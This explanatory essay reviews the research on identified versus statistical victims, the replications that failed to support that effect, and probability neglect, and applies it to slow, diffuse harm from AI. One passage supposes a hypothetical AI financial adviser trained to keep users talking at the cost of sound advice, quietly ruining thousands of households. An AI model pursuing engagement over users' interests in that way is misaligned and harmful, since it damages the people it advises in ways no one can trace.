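# Why statistical and diffuse harms rarely cause public alarm, and what that means for slow harm from AI

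## What is a statistical or diffuse harm, and what counts as public alarm?

People often respond more strongly to a harm with a visible victim than to a larger one that appears only as a change in a rate. The standard example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The life you save may be your own* (1968). He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation. He predicted that small donations would swamp the post office, even though the operation would only prolong her life until Christmas. Then he imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths. In that case, he wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens by quoting this passage. The effect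 is the claimed tendency to give more help to one identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need.

Schelling's own purpose was practical. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the idea to a dispute between the United States Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised it. In 1950 RAND analysts worked out the best way to bomb the Soviet Union on a fixed budget. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The analysts had given the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them, and the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists spent the next decade trying to work out how to value those lives. Schelling, who had worked at RAND, avoided that problem. He left the worth of a particular person's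 life to moral argument and asked what it is worth to people to lower their own small risk of dying.

Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million residents where a clean-air policy cuts each person's risk of early death by one in 500,000. A health official can expect the policy to save two lives, while a resident sees their own risk fall by 0.0002 percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, but almost everyone sees such harms as the resident does, which explains much of the public's indifference to them.

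### Statistical harm and identified victims

*The Rights of Statistical People*, by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2000), distinguishes two meanings of "statistical life". It can mean a real life that analysts expect a hazard to take, though they cannot say whose, or merely a sum of small risks across a population. Heinzerling argues that the second meaning does not hold up, because the analysts who favour it also adjust their figures for the years of life lost, which makes sense only if somebody dies. She also suspects that some people privately believe statistical victims exist only on paper, as products of a risk assessor's cautious assumptions. That belief would justify ignoring the victims only if the true number of deaths were zero, and an estimate can be too high without the true number being zero.

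A statistical harm is one that people know only as a raised rate or an expected number of victims. The victims are real, but no one can link the harm to particular people. Sometimes the link can be made later, as in Jenni and Loewenstein's example of air travel. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 among the millions who fly, but once a plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120, and there is a passenger list. With other hazards, Heinzerling notes, the people killed may remain unidentifiable even after death. Public alarm is harder to arouse when the victims are never identified.

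An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to be harmed or at risk, even if they know little else about that person. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) contrasts the injured passenger in a wrecked car at a street corner with the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow. The passenger counts as identified even if nobody knows their name. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) uses an even looser standard, under which a victim is identified once it is settled who the victim is, even if potential helpers learn nothing else. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) extends the definition to groups, referring to "persons and groups identified as those at high risk of great harm".

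Heinzerling doubts that people are moved by being able to identify a victim. When somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, no one could tell who would swallow the next one, yet the response was intense. Meanwhile, city dwellers walk past homeless people whose need is plainly visible. She concludes that people's response depends less on whether they can identify a victim than on whether they identify with one. The two cases are weak evidence for that because they differ in so many other ways. The poisoned capsules had already killed people, a criminal was at large, and Tylenol sat in ordinary bathroom cabinets. But the cases do show that people don't always ignore statistical harms.

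### Diffuse harm

A diffuse harm falls in small amounts on many people, places or years. Writers often confuse it with statistical harm, and the two overlap, but either can occur alone. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, describes a mine in which one worker is trapped and will certainly die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 others, lowering each one's risk of death by almost one percentage point, so the expected number of lives saved is nearly the same. Those 100 miners are statistical victims, but the danger to them is concentrated because they work at one site for one employer, and they could strike over it.

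Rare catastrophes are another example of statistical harm that is not diffuse. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, summarised a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Marc Lipsitch and Nicholas Evans which argues that society may protect people less well against large, unlikely disasters than against small, frequent accidents. The future victims of such a disaster are statistical today, but if it happens, the harm will not be thinly spread. Conversely, a bank that overcharges each of a million customers by ten cents a month does diffuse harm without any statistical victims, because its ledger lists every one of them.

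Harms that are both statistical and diffuse are the hardest to raise alarm about. Suppose 100 million adults take advice from the same AI system on money, work and health, and the advice raises the share who suffer some common misfortune in a given year, such as a ruinous debt, from 1.00% to 1.01%. The number of cases rises from 1,000,000 a year to 1,010,000, so the system causes 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day.

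Without other evidence, the chance that the adviser was to blame for any one of the 1,010,000 cases is about one in a hundred. Examining the case will rarely give a better estimate, because people ruined themselves with the same kinds of debt long before the adviser existed. A debt counsellor whose district holds 2,000 users would expect 20 cases in a normal year and 20.2 with the adviser in use. Each user's added risk is one in 10,000 a year. Suppose each would pay $20 a year to remove that risk. Few people would write to a legislator over that amount, but the harm would total $2 billion a year, or $200,000 for each extra victim. Economists use the same division to value a statistical life.

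The figure of 10,000 is also net. An adviser that ruined 30,000 people and saved 20,000 others from ruin would produce the same rates, and the 30,000 would be just as invisible.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The adviser would be misaligned if training had taught it to keep people talking even when that made its advice less sound. Some researchers expect much of the harm from such systems to be slow, because many small decisions, each slightly off, could do damage without any single failure to point to. This is called accumulative AI risk.

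Philosophers disagree about whether a harm like the adviser's deserves less urgency than a trapped miner. Stefánsson reports that some think only the expected number of lives matters, while others see a moral reason to favour the identified person. He defends the second view by arguing that an added chance of survival matters more, morally, for someone who has almost none, just as a first pair of shoes is worth more than a fourth. On this view, lifting one miner from near-certain death to near-certain survival counts for more than 100 gains of one percentage point each. But he allows that the value of extra chances may rise again when a person is already very close to safety. The adviser's users, at about 99%, may well be in that range, so his argument gives only uncertain support for treating their losses as less urgent.

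### Concern, alarm and action

Surveys measure concern, which is the worry people report when a pollster asks about a subject the pollster has chosen. Reporting it takes little effort. Public alarm is narrower. It is widespread worry about a particular harm, with people pressing for a response now. A user who tells an interviewer that AI makes her uneasy is expressing concern. If millions of users learned of the 10,000 ruined households and demanded that the company withdraw the adviser this month, that would be alarm. Besides reporting their worry in surveys, people would cancel accounts and call officials, and politicians would feel obliged to hold hearings.

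Action is whatever anyone then does about the harm, whether a company changes its product, a regulator sets a limit or people alter their habits. It can follow alarm, but it can also happen without it. American agencies routinely write rules to prevent deaths that nobody is protesting about, based on calculations that use the rate of death and a dollar value for each statistical life. According to Heinzerling, at the end of the 1990s that value was $5.8 million at the Environmental Protection Agency, $5 million at the Consumer Product Safety Commission and $2.5 million at the Department of Transportation. She thinks the practice is wrong, since the law would never let one person kill another on the ground that prevention cost too much.

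The public may also be alarmed by something other than the harm. Banzhaf recounts that in 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency assigned a lower value to the statistical lives of elderly people, reasoning that they had fewer years left to lose. The public heard of a "senior death discount", Congress took up the protest, and the agency retreated. People were angry at the price officials had put on old people's deaths. The discount had a nickname, a government agency had set it, and it insulted a recognisable group that most people hope to live long enough to join.

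For these reasons, a poll in which most people say they worry about AI does not establish that any particular harm from it would alarm them. The absence of alarm also does not prove that a harm is going unchecked.

### Four questions

Whether a harm alarms the public depends on whether it moves people emotionally, whether they notice it, whether anyone can tie it to a cause, and whether journalists and politicians take it up.

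Jenni and Loewenstein describe four differences between identified and statistical victims, any of which might explain why people respond to them differently. First, identified victims have faces and stories. Second, their fate is usually certain unless somebody intervenes, whereas each possible statistical victim faces only a probability of harm. Third, they make up a large share of the group at risk, often all of it, and people worry more about a danger concentrated in one place or population than about one spread across a country. Fourth, decisions about identified victims usually come after something has gone wrong, when people may be looking for someone to blame, while decisions about statistical victims come before. The adviser's harm resembles the statistical case in all four respects. Somebody will almost certainly be ruined today, but the chance that it will be any given user is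 tiny.

People must also notice a harm before it can alarm them. Someone who would be appalled by 10,000 ruined households may live among them for years and see nothing unusual. Gradual change makes a harm even harder to notice. If the adviser's effect built up over a decade, the yearly rate would rise by a thousandth of a percentage point each year, and each year would look like the one before.

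Even if people notice more ruin around them, they may have no way to connect it with the adviser, since debt has many causes and this one leaves no distinctive mark. Heinzerling points out that the diseases environmental rules aim to prevent typically appear long after exposure, which makes it hard to link the two clearly and helps scientific disagreement persist. People can still be persuaded of a link without proof of its mechanism. By her account, scientists identified the step by which cigarette smoke leads to lung cancer only in 1996, after decades of statistical and biological research had already persuaded most people of the link.

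Finally, news organisations and politicians have limited space and time, and both find it easier to deal with an event on a particular day than with a rate. The adviser causes no such event, though there may be a report with a table. Whether that becomes a story depends on what else is going on, who is willing to be quoted, and whether an official or rival company gains from pressing the point.

These questions do not come in a fixed order, and an unfavourable answer to one can change or fail to prevent alarm. A newspaper investigation can make people notice a harm, suggest its cause and introduce them to an affected family, all in one morning. In the Tylenol case, people were alarmed even though nobody knew who the next victims would be. Progress on one question may also leave the others unchanged. A statistician who found the extra 10,000 cases by comparing users of the adviser with similar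 non-users would have gone a long way towards establishing the cause, but most of the public might still never hear of it.

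## Do people care more about one identified person than about many?

Schelling's prediction about the girl and the Massachusetts hospitals was a guess. Psychologists later tested it by paying people a few dollars and inviting them to donate some of the money. The early results supported him, but most of the larger experiments in recent years have not. This matters because the identifiable victim effect is the usual explanation for why statistical harms leave people unmoved, and it can't explain much if it is tiny.

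### The early experiments

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known test in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology products. Each person also received a letter inviting them to give any part of the money to Save the Children. One version contained only figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The other had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that any gift would go to her. Participants sealed their gifts in envelopes to avoid pressure from the experimenter. Among participants who read nothing besides the letter, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

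Before the letter, the researchers gave the remaining participants a short lesson on research showing that people react more strongly to specific people in need than to statistics. Its example was a child stuck in a Texas well who drew over $700,000 in donations. In this group, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures hardly changed, at $1.26. The lesson made the two amounts similar only by reducing gifts to Rokia. Across both letters, the average gift was $1.31 with the lesson and $2.00 without it.

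Small and colleagues wondered whether people had taken the lesson as a hint that Rokia was getting too much. They repeated the experiment with 99 other people and, for half of them, reworded the lesson to say that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. They then dropped the lesson and tested a letter that combined Rokia's story with the figures. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading her story alone, $1.14 after reading the figures alone, and $1.43 after reading both, so true information about how many others were hungry made them less generous to the one child they could help.

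In the last experiment, participants first either solved arithmetic problems or wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave significantly less to Rokia, but the task made no difference to how much people gave when shown the statistics. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought can weaken sympathy for one person but does little to create sympathy for millions. If so, explaining the bias to the public would do little for the victims of a diffuse harm.

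Small and colleagues had weaker evidence that sympathy drove the gifts than this conclusion suggests. After the first experiment, they asked people how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and neither the choice of letter nor the lesson changed the answers significantly. But feelings and gifts were more strongly correlated among people who read Rokia's letter without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), a pattern the researchers call suggestive.

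Rokia's letter also differs from the statistical letter in many ways at once. It has a face, a name and an age, and it concerns one child rather than millions. Small and Loewenstein had earlier tried to isolate the effect of the victim having already been chosen. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs by drawing a card. Those who kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second gave $2.12.

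The gap was smaller outside the laboratory, when the researchers wrote to 234 people around Pittsburgh asking for money to house a needy family through Habitat for Humanity. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen the family, and the other half said it would choose later. People gave an average of $2.93 in the first case and $2.33 in the second. Both letters described the same four families, and neither revealed which one would get the house.

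These results seemed to count against a rival explanation. Jenni and Loewenstein had listed four differences between identified and statistical victims and found strong support for only one, the victims' share of the group at risk. But in the token experiment the victim was one loser among the same few whether the number came out early or late, so the share could not explain the gap.

Kogut and Ritov narrowed the claim in 2005. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment, in which 112 students at the Hebrew University considered either one sick child or a group of eight who needed a costly life-saving treatment. Some students saw names, ages and a picture, and others saw none of these. Students said they would give more to a single child when the child was identified. Identifying the group of eight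 did not raise the amount, and may have lowered it. Kogut and Ritov proposed that people see an individual as a coherent unit and respond with feeling, whereas a group holds their attention less well.

### What happened when others repeated them

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions specified in advance. They used the same photograph, slightly distorted, and gave the children American names. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give any whole number of dollars towards a drug. The students in Jerusalem could name any sum, so only the patterns in the two columns below can be compared.

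| Average offer | Kogut and Ritov | Majumder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One child, identified | 52.96 | $2.75 |
| One child, unidentified | 36.06 | $2.85 |
| Eight children, identified | 29.95 | $2.72 |
| Eight children, unidentified | 45.37 | $2.70 |

The figures in the right-hand column differ by no more than 15 cents, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The new sample was large enough to detect an effect far weaker than the original. The left-hand column shows much larger differences, but each figure comes from 30 students or fewer, and in three of the four groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the offers varied, was larger than the average.

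In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the Rokia study with hypothetical donations and also found no effect. At the upper limit of their estimate, identifying the victim accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in what people offered. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the original study.

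Maier and colleagues also went back over the older research. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which statistically pooled 41 comparisons from 22 experiments, had found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying the victim and giving more, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Rokia experiment, where gifts had a standard deviation of about $2, that would be roughly 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues observed. According to Majumder and colleagues, the three experiments in the pool with the most statistical power found effects of almost zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found r = 0.004.

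Small experiments tend to exaggerate an effect if journals prefer positive results. With 30 people in a group, only a large gap will be statistically significant, so the experiments that happen to find large gaps are published and the rest are not. Lee and Feeley looked for this publication bias and found little cause for concern, but Maier and colleagues, using a different method, found moderate evidence of it. Their corrected average was r = 0.002, equivalent to a difference of less than a cent in the Rokia experiment, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Any such correction depends on assumptions about which results are published, but the largest experiments gave nearly the same answer without correction.

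Participants in Maier's and Majumder's studies did not give away any real money. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 3,671 participants whose choices affected real payments to children in need. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the study for its design before anyone knew the results. Each participant chose between two options, each of which set a payment to themselves and a donation to a child. In one experiment, the researchers either had already drawn the child at random from a group or would do so afterwards, much as Small and Loewenstein had done with their losers. In the other, some participants saw the child's photograph and learned the child's name, age, gender and nationality, while others learned nothing about the child. Vu and colleagues expected identifying the child to make participants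 more generous in both experiments, but it did not do so in either when participants knew what their choice would do for the child.

*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a wider survey of the field, a preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam that has not yet been peer reviewed. The survey also found that the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, though that report may be the one by Vu and colleagues and so not separate evidence. Across all research on giving, about 60% of the replications they examined reached the same conclusion as the original study, so this effect has done worse than most.

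### Could the replications have missed it?

Some replications may have failed because they used imaginary money. Small and Loewenstein had suggested that people may feel less when nothing is at stake. When 42 students read the Habitat letter without being asked for cash, those whose letter described a family already chosen felt no more sympathy than the others. But Kogut and Ritov's students also answered a hypothetical question in the experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated, so imaginary money cannot explain why that replication failed. It is a more plausible explanation for Rokia, because the one replication in FORRT's record, unlike the original study, did not give participants five real dollars. Vu and colleagues did use real money, and they found no advantage for photographed children.

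Majumder and colleagues point to a related weakness in their own design. Their scale stopped at $5, and many participants chose the maximum, including about 36% of those who read about an identified American child or group. A ceiling can hide differences, but this scale still showed a clear gap between American and Russian children. The Rokia experiment also had a $5 ceiling.

Online participants may be less engaged than people a researcher approaches in person. The gap between American and Russian children also counts against this explanation, since people clicking through without reading would not have produced it. The effect may be real among students on a campus and absent elsewhere, in which case we could still learn little from it about how a national public reacts to harm.

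Changes to the materials are harder to dismiss. The distorted photograph might have mattered, and another replication with the original picture would easily settle that. Vu and colleagues made a bigger change by offering only two options. In the token experiment, almost the same share of students gave something whether or not they knew the loser's number, but the amounts they gave differed. A choice between two fixed options could miss that difference. It should have detected the Habitat result, though, where 69.5% of people gave to a family already chosen and 56.9% to one not yet chosen.

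The public may have changed. Kogut and Ritov collected their data in or before 2005, and Majumder and colleagues collected theirs in 2019. Charities have long used individual children in their appeals, and donors may have learned to discount them, much as the lesson taught people to discount Rokia. Majumder and colleagues think a change over time unlikely, because other replications have reproduced findings from 1985 and 1997. That answer is weak, since those findings concerned different habits of mind, such as people's belief that they are better than average. The meta-analysis gives a better answer. It covered research up to 2015, including the experiment with 12,802 participants, so if the public learned to resist these appeals, it did so within about ten years of the first results.

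None of these objections is a good reason to think the effect is close to the size first reported, but together they leave room for a small effect in particular settings, such as a face-to-face request for cash.

### Compassion fade and insensitivity to scope

Discussions of the identifiable victim effect often include two other claims about how people respond as the number of victims grows. Compassion fade is the claim that people become less willing to help as the number rises, so that eight children receive less than one child would. Insensitivity to scope is the claim that help rises much less than the number does, or not at all. If eight children received as much as one, that would contradict compassion fade and support insensitivity to scope.

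Kogut and Ritov's experiment is good evidence for compassion fade if taken at face value. Students offered 43% less for eight identified children than for one. Researchers who favour the idea suggest that people turn their attention away from large numbers of victims to avoid being overwhelmed. If they are right, publicising that the AI adviser ruins 10,000 households each year might make people care less about them.

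Later studies give little support to the idea that compassion fades as numbers grow. In the larger replication, offers for identified children were $2.75 for one and $2.72 for eight. Majumder and colleagues also list several recent studies in which larger numbers drew more help or feeling. Hagman and colleagues found more compassion for eight children than for one, and Moche and colleagues found that three adults drew more help than one. The CORE Team and Feldman found that people gave larger proportions when more children were affected. Hart and colleagues found no significant difference between an individual and a group in either of two studies. Compassion may still fade in some settings, but it is not safe to assume that large numbers make people care less.

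Insensitivity to scope has held up better, and the same replication tests it well. Participants heard that the drug would cost $500,000, whether it would save one child or eight. They offered no more to save eight, even though the cost per child was one-eighth as much. Majumder and colleagues say that this may itself violate the principle that larger problems deserve more resources.

The result also has an innocent explanation. Someone who gives what they can spare will give the same to any good cause, and someone who would have given $2.75 out of $5 cannot give eight times as much. Each participant also saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Small and colleagues suggest that an absolute number of lives is hard to judge because it has no familiar scale, whereas a percentage runs from 0 to 100.

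Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported evidence in 1997 that people rely on percentages when valuing lives saved. Their participants preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The 4,500 were 41% of the people at risk in the first case and under 2% in the second. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, such a preference is unjustified, because learning about people we cannot help is no reason to do less for those we can. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization*, set out to replicate two of the 1997 experiments, and Majumder and colleagues cite that work as a reason for caution about the original finding.

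If people do judge harm by the share of a group affected, they are likely to worry little about the adviser's victims, who are only one in 10,000 of its users. If the same 10,000 households made up half of a town of 20,000 households, the total loss would be no greater, but few people would think of it as a small change in a rate.

There is some evidence that better presentation can help people take account of numbers. Lake reports that "unit asking" has survived replication. In this technique, fundraisers ask donors to consider helping one person before deciding how many to help, so that donors scale up from a single case. For a diffuse harm, that suggests describing what happens to one ruined household before giving the total, though so far the evidence concerns donations to charity.

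### What the experiments still support

Identification may still matter a little in some conditions. Lee and Feeley's pooled effect was larger for a single identified victim (r = .10) and slightly negative for identified groups, though their result comes from the same older literature that Maier and colleagues found to be biased. Majumder and colleagues also list a 2023 study by Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker in which adding a photograph increased donations.

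Who the victims are seems to matter more than whether they have been identified. Majumder and colleagues also told some participants that the identified children were American and others that they were Russian. Offers averaged $2.94 for a single American child and $2.58 for a single Russian child. For groups of eight, they were $2.80 and $2.22. This fits Heinzerling's suspicion that people respond to victims they identify with. It also suggests that slow harm to people whom the wider public sees as outsiders would be unlikely to cause alarm, even if the victims were named and pictured.

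Every participant in the replications was shown an appeal, so the results do not show that the public treats a visible victim and a raised rate alike. People who read the figures about Malawi learned of its hungry children because a researcher handed them a letter and asked for money. Diffuse harms usually lack such an appeal, and Lake lists direct requests among the methods that reliably raise money. A trapped miner's family can ask for help, but a household that the adviser has ruined does not know it is one of the extra 10,000, so it has no reason to ask for help on that account. When a named victim transforms a campaign, or a chatbot user's suicide changes how people feel about AI, the reason may be that many more people hear about the harm, even if each of them feels no more than they would on reading a statistic.

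People also sometimes prefer not to know how their choices affect others. Vu and colleagues based their experiments on an earlier one by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which 73% of participants accepted $5 instead of $6 so that a stranger would get $5 instead of $1. Other participants saw only their own payments unless they clicked a button to reveal the stranger's. Clicking was free, but the generous choice became much less common because some people didn't click and took the larger sum. Across 33,603 such decisions, the share of generous choices falls by 16 percentage points when the consequences are hidden in this way. Vu and colleagues also found that people gave less to an unidentified child when they had to find out for themselves what their choice would do.

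The consequences of a diffuse harm are hidden from the start. The adviser's satisfied users, its investors and the officials who might regulate it would each have to go looking for the 10,000 cases, and each has some reason not to. This is an inference from experiments with small payments between strangers, and nobody has tested it on a harm of this kind. But the experimental finding is based on far more decisions than the early work on identified victims was.

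Sympathy may also be the wrong emotion to study. The donors in the Pennsylvania student centre were giving to relieve hunger in Mali and had no reason to fear for themselves. If the public became alarmed about a product that 100 million people use, people would be partly afraid for their own households. The closest test that Majumder and colleagues list is by Byrd and Białek, who found no strong support for the idea that identified victims make people more likely to follow public health recommendations.

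## Why does fear follow vividness more than probability?

People who fear for their own household, unlike donors to a hungry child, have a personal reason to care about probability, because it is their own chance of being hurt. Yet in *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that fear tends to push probability out of mind. People who picture a terrible outcome react to how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. After a plane crash, for example, some people who admit that the risk of flying is tiny still take the train, partly because they expect to be anxious on the plane.

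Sunstein claims that people hardly distinguish one small probability from another, whether or not they are frightened. He also makes the bolder claim that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, even the difference between 1% and 99% matters surprisingly little. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### Small risks look alike

Sunstein cites research in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to insure against a risk. The average was the same whether the chance of loss was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of these figures, which is hard to judge on its own. But seeing two figures together does not help much. Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times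 as many injuries.

People also tend to sort hazards into safe and unsafe. In insurance experiments, they pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss to cover one above it. Sunstein reports a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per trip. That answer seems reasonable for a single trip, but someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, which add up to a 1% risk of dying.

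### Paying to avoid a shock

The bolder claim rests most heavily on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine being due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to get out of it. The bad outcome was a $20 penalty for some people and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others. Sunstein gives these median answers.

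| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, and a 99% chance costs $19.80. People offered five times the average loss to avoid the small chance and slightly less than the average loss to avoid the large one. A shock has no market price, but if avoiding a 99% chance of one is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about ten cents, and people offered 70 times that.

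Suppose 10,000 people face the shock and a government collects what they offer to avoid it. If the risk is 1%, the government would raise $70,000 and prevent 100 shocks, at $700 each. If the risk is 99%, it would raise $100,000 and prevent 9,900 shocks, at about $10 each. A government that faced both hazards and divided its budget in proportion to these offers would spend 41% of the money on 1% of the shocks.

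People pay no such premium to avoid dull losses. If the same 10,000 people each faced a 99% chance of losing $20, they would offer $180,000 to prevent $198,000 in expected losses. That is roughly what the losses are worth, so it does not offset the excess they would spend to prevent the unlikely shock.

Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute the pattern to how people feel about the outcomes. They argue that when an outcome is rich in emotion, people respond strongly when it goes from impossible to possible or from possible to certain, but less to changes in between. Even a small chance of an electric shock, for example, causes most of the dread that a certain shock would.

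### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested the idea on a more realistic hazard. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told only that the disease was cancer, and others that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". They chose from a list of amounts ranging from $0 to $800 or more. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports the results of the same experiment at Harvard.

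| Average offer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain wording | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, vivid wording | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain wording | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, vivid wording | $211 | $250 | 1.2 times |

If people paid in proportion to risk, payments would rise tenfold in every row. None of the increases comes close, which supports the modest claim. The Chicago students who read the vivid wording in effect offered $133 million per cancer case prevented when the risk was one in a million, but $24 million when it was one in 100,000.

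The evidence for the bolder claim is weaker. At both Chicago and Harvard, offers varied less with the risk when the wording was vivid, as Sunstein had predicted. But the difference between the wordings was not statistically significant at Chicago, and one of the Harvard groups had only 13 students. Sunstein and Zeckhauser write that people who read the vivid description were insensitive to probability. The median offer at Chicago was indeed $100 at both levels of risk, but the average offer was 81% higher at the greater risk.

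The list of amounts probably made all the students look less sensitive to probability than they were. At the $5.8 million that the Environmental Protection Agency once assigned to a statistical life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $5.80 and removing a one-in-100,000 risk is worth $58. The smallest amount above zero on the list was $25, so a student who wanted to pay something to remove the smaller risk had to choose at least four times the agency's figure. This narrows the gap between the amounts offered for the two risks.

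### Is emotion to blame?

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat any part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. That attempt failed, though it tested a pleasant outcome. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of the 20 who imagined having only a 1% chance of getting their choice, 14 (70%) preferred the kiss, compared with 7 (35%) of the 20 who were sure to get it. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice. Of these, 47% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction.

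Fear may work differently from hope, so the failed replication does not refute the shock result. But that result comes from the same paper, and FORRT lists no independent attempt to repeat it. In a related test, described in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked how much money people would need to accept a painful but harmless shock. The amount did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance of receiving the shock.

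Better support comes from Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They asked 40 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug, such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between drugs with different chances of different side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with losing the sum that student had named for it. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

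A student who treated the two problems alike would choose the same way in both, but on average the students reversed their choice 46.4% of the time. They took the option with the better expected value in 61.0% of the problems about money but in only 49.4% of those about side effects, which is no better than chance.

Careless answers could also produce reversals, so Pachur and colleagues compared the choices with several rules people might have followed. With money, people commonly weighed the size of the loss against its probability. With side effects, they more often avoided whichever option had the worse outcome, regardless of its probability. In another study, the researchers tracked what information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. This is the most direct evidence for the bolder claim, though all the choices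 were hypothetical.

Some researchers have found that people can pay more attention to probability when a choice is more emotional. *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing* describes a card game in which players turn over cards one at a time and risk hitting a loss. Immediate feedback makes the "hot" version of the game more emotional than the "cold" version, and players of the hot version concentrated more on the probability of losing. The odds in the hot game change with every card, which could draw attention to them, but the effect persisted when the researchers postponed the feedback to remove that feature.

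McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) proposes an explanation that does not depend on emotion. People can easily calculate 1% of $20, but not 1% of an electric shock, so they may respond weakly to probability whenever the outcome is not a number. This would explain the shock result and the Basel side effects as well as emotion does. The arsenic experiment separates the two explanations a little, since cancer is not a number whether the description is plain or vivid. Even with plain wording, offers rose far less than tenfold, and the added effect of vivid wording was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that the word "cancer" frightens people by itself, so the plain wording was not free of emotion.

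Both explanations have similar implications for public alarm, because most of what people fear is not a sum of money. Fear also appears to be less sensitive to probability than spending is. Sunstein describes experiments in which volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of receiving one had no effect. When other researchers asked people to price risky investments, the prices reflected the probability of a loss, but the worry people reported hardly did.

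### Dread and ease of recall

Some hazards call up frightening images much more easily than others. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes how Peters and Slovic reduced the qualities that shape how people perceive risk to two factors. The first is dread, which rises with a hazard's potential for catastrophe and with people's sense that they cannot control it. The second is how unknown the hazard is, which is greater if it is new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. These qualities can affect fear more than the probability of harm does. For example, many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, even though they know driving is more dangerous.

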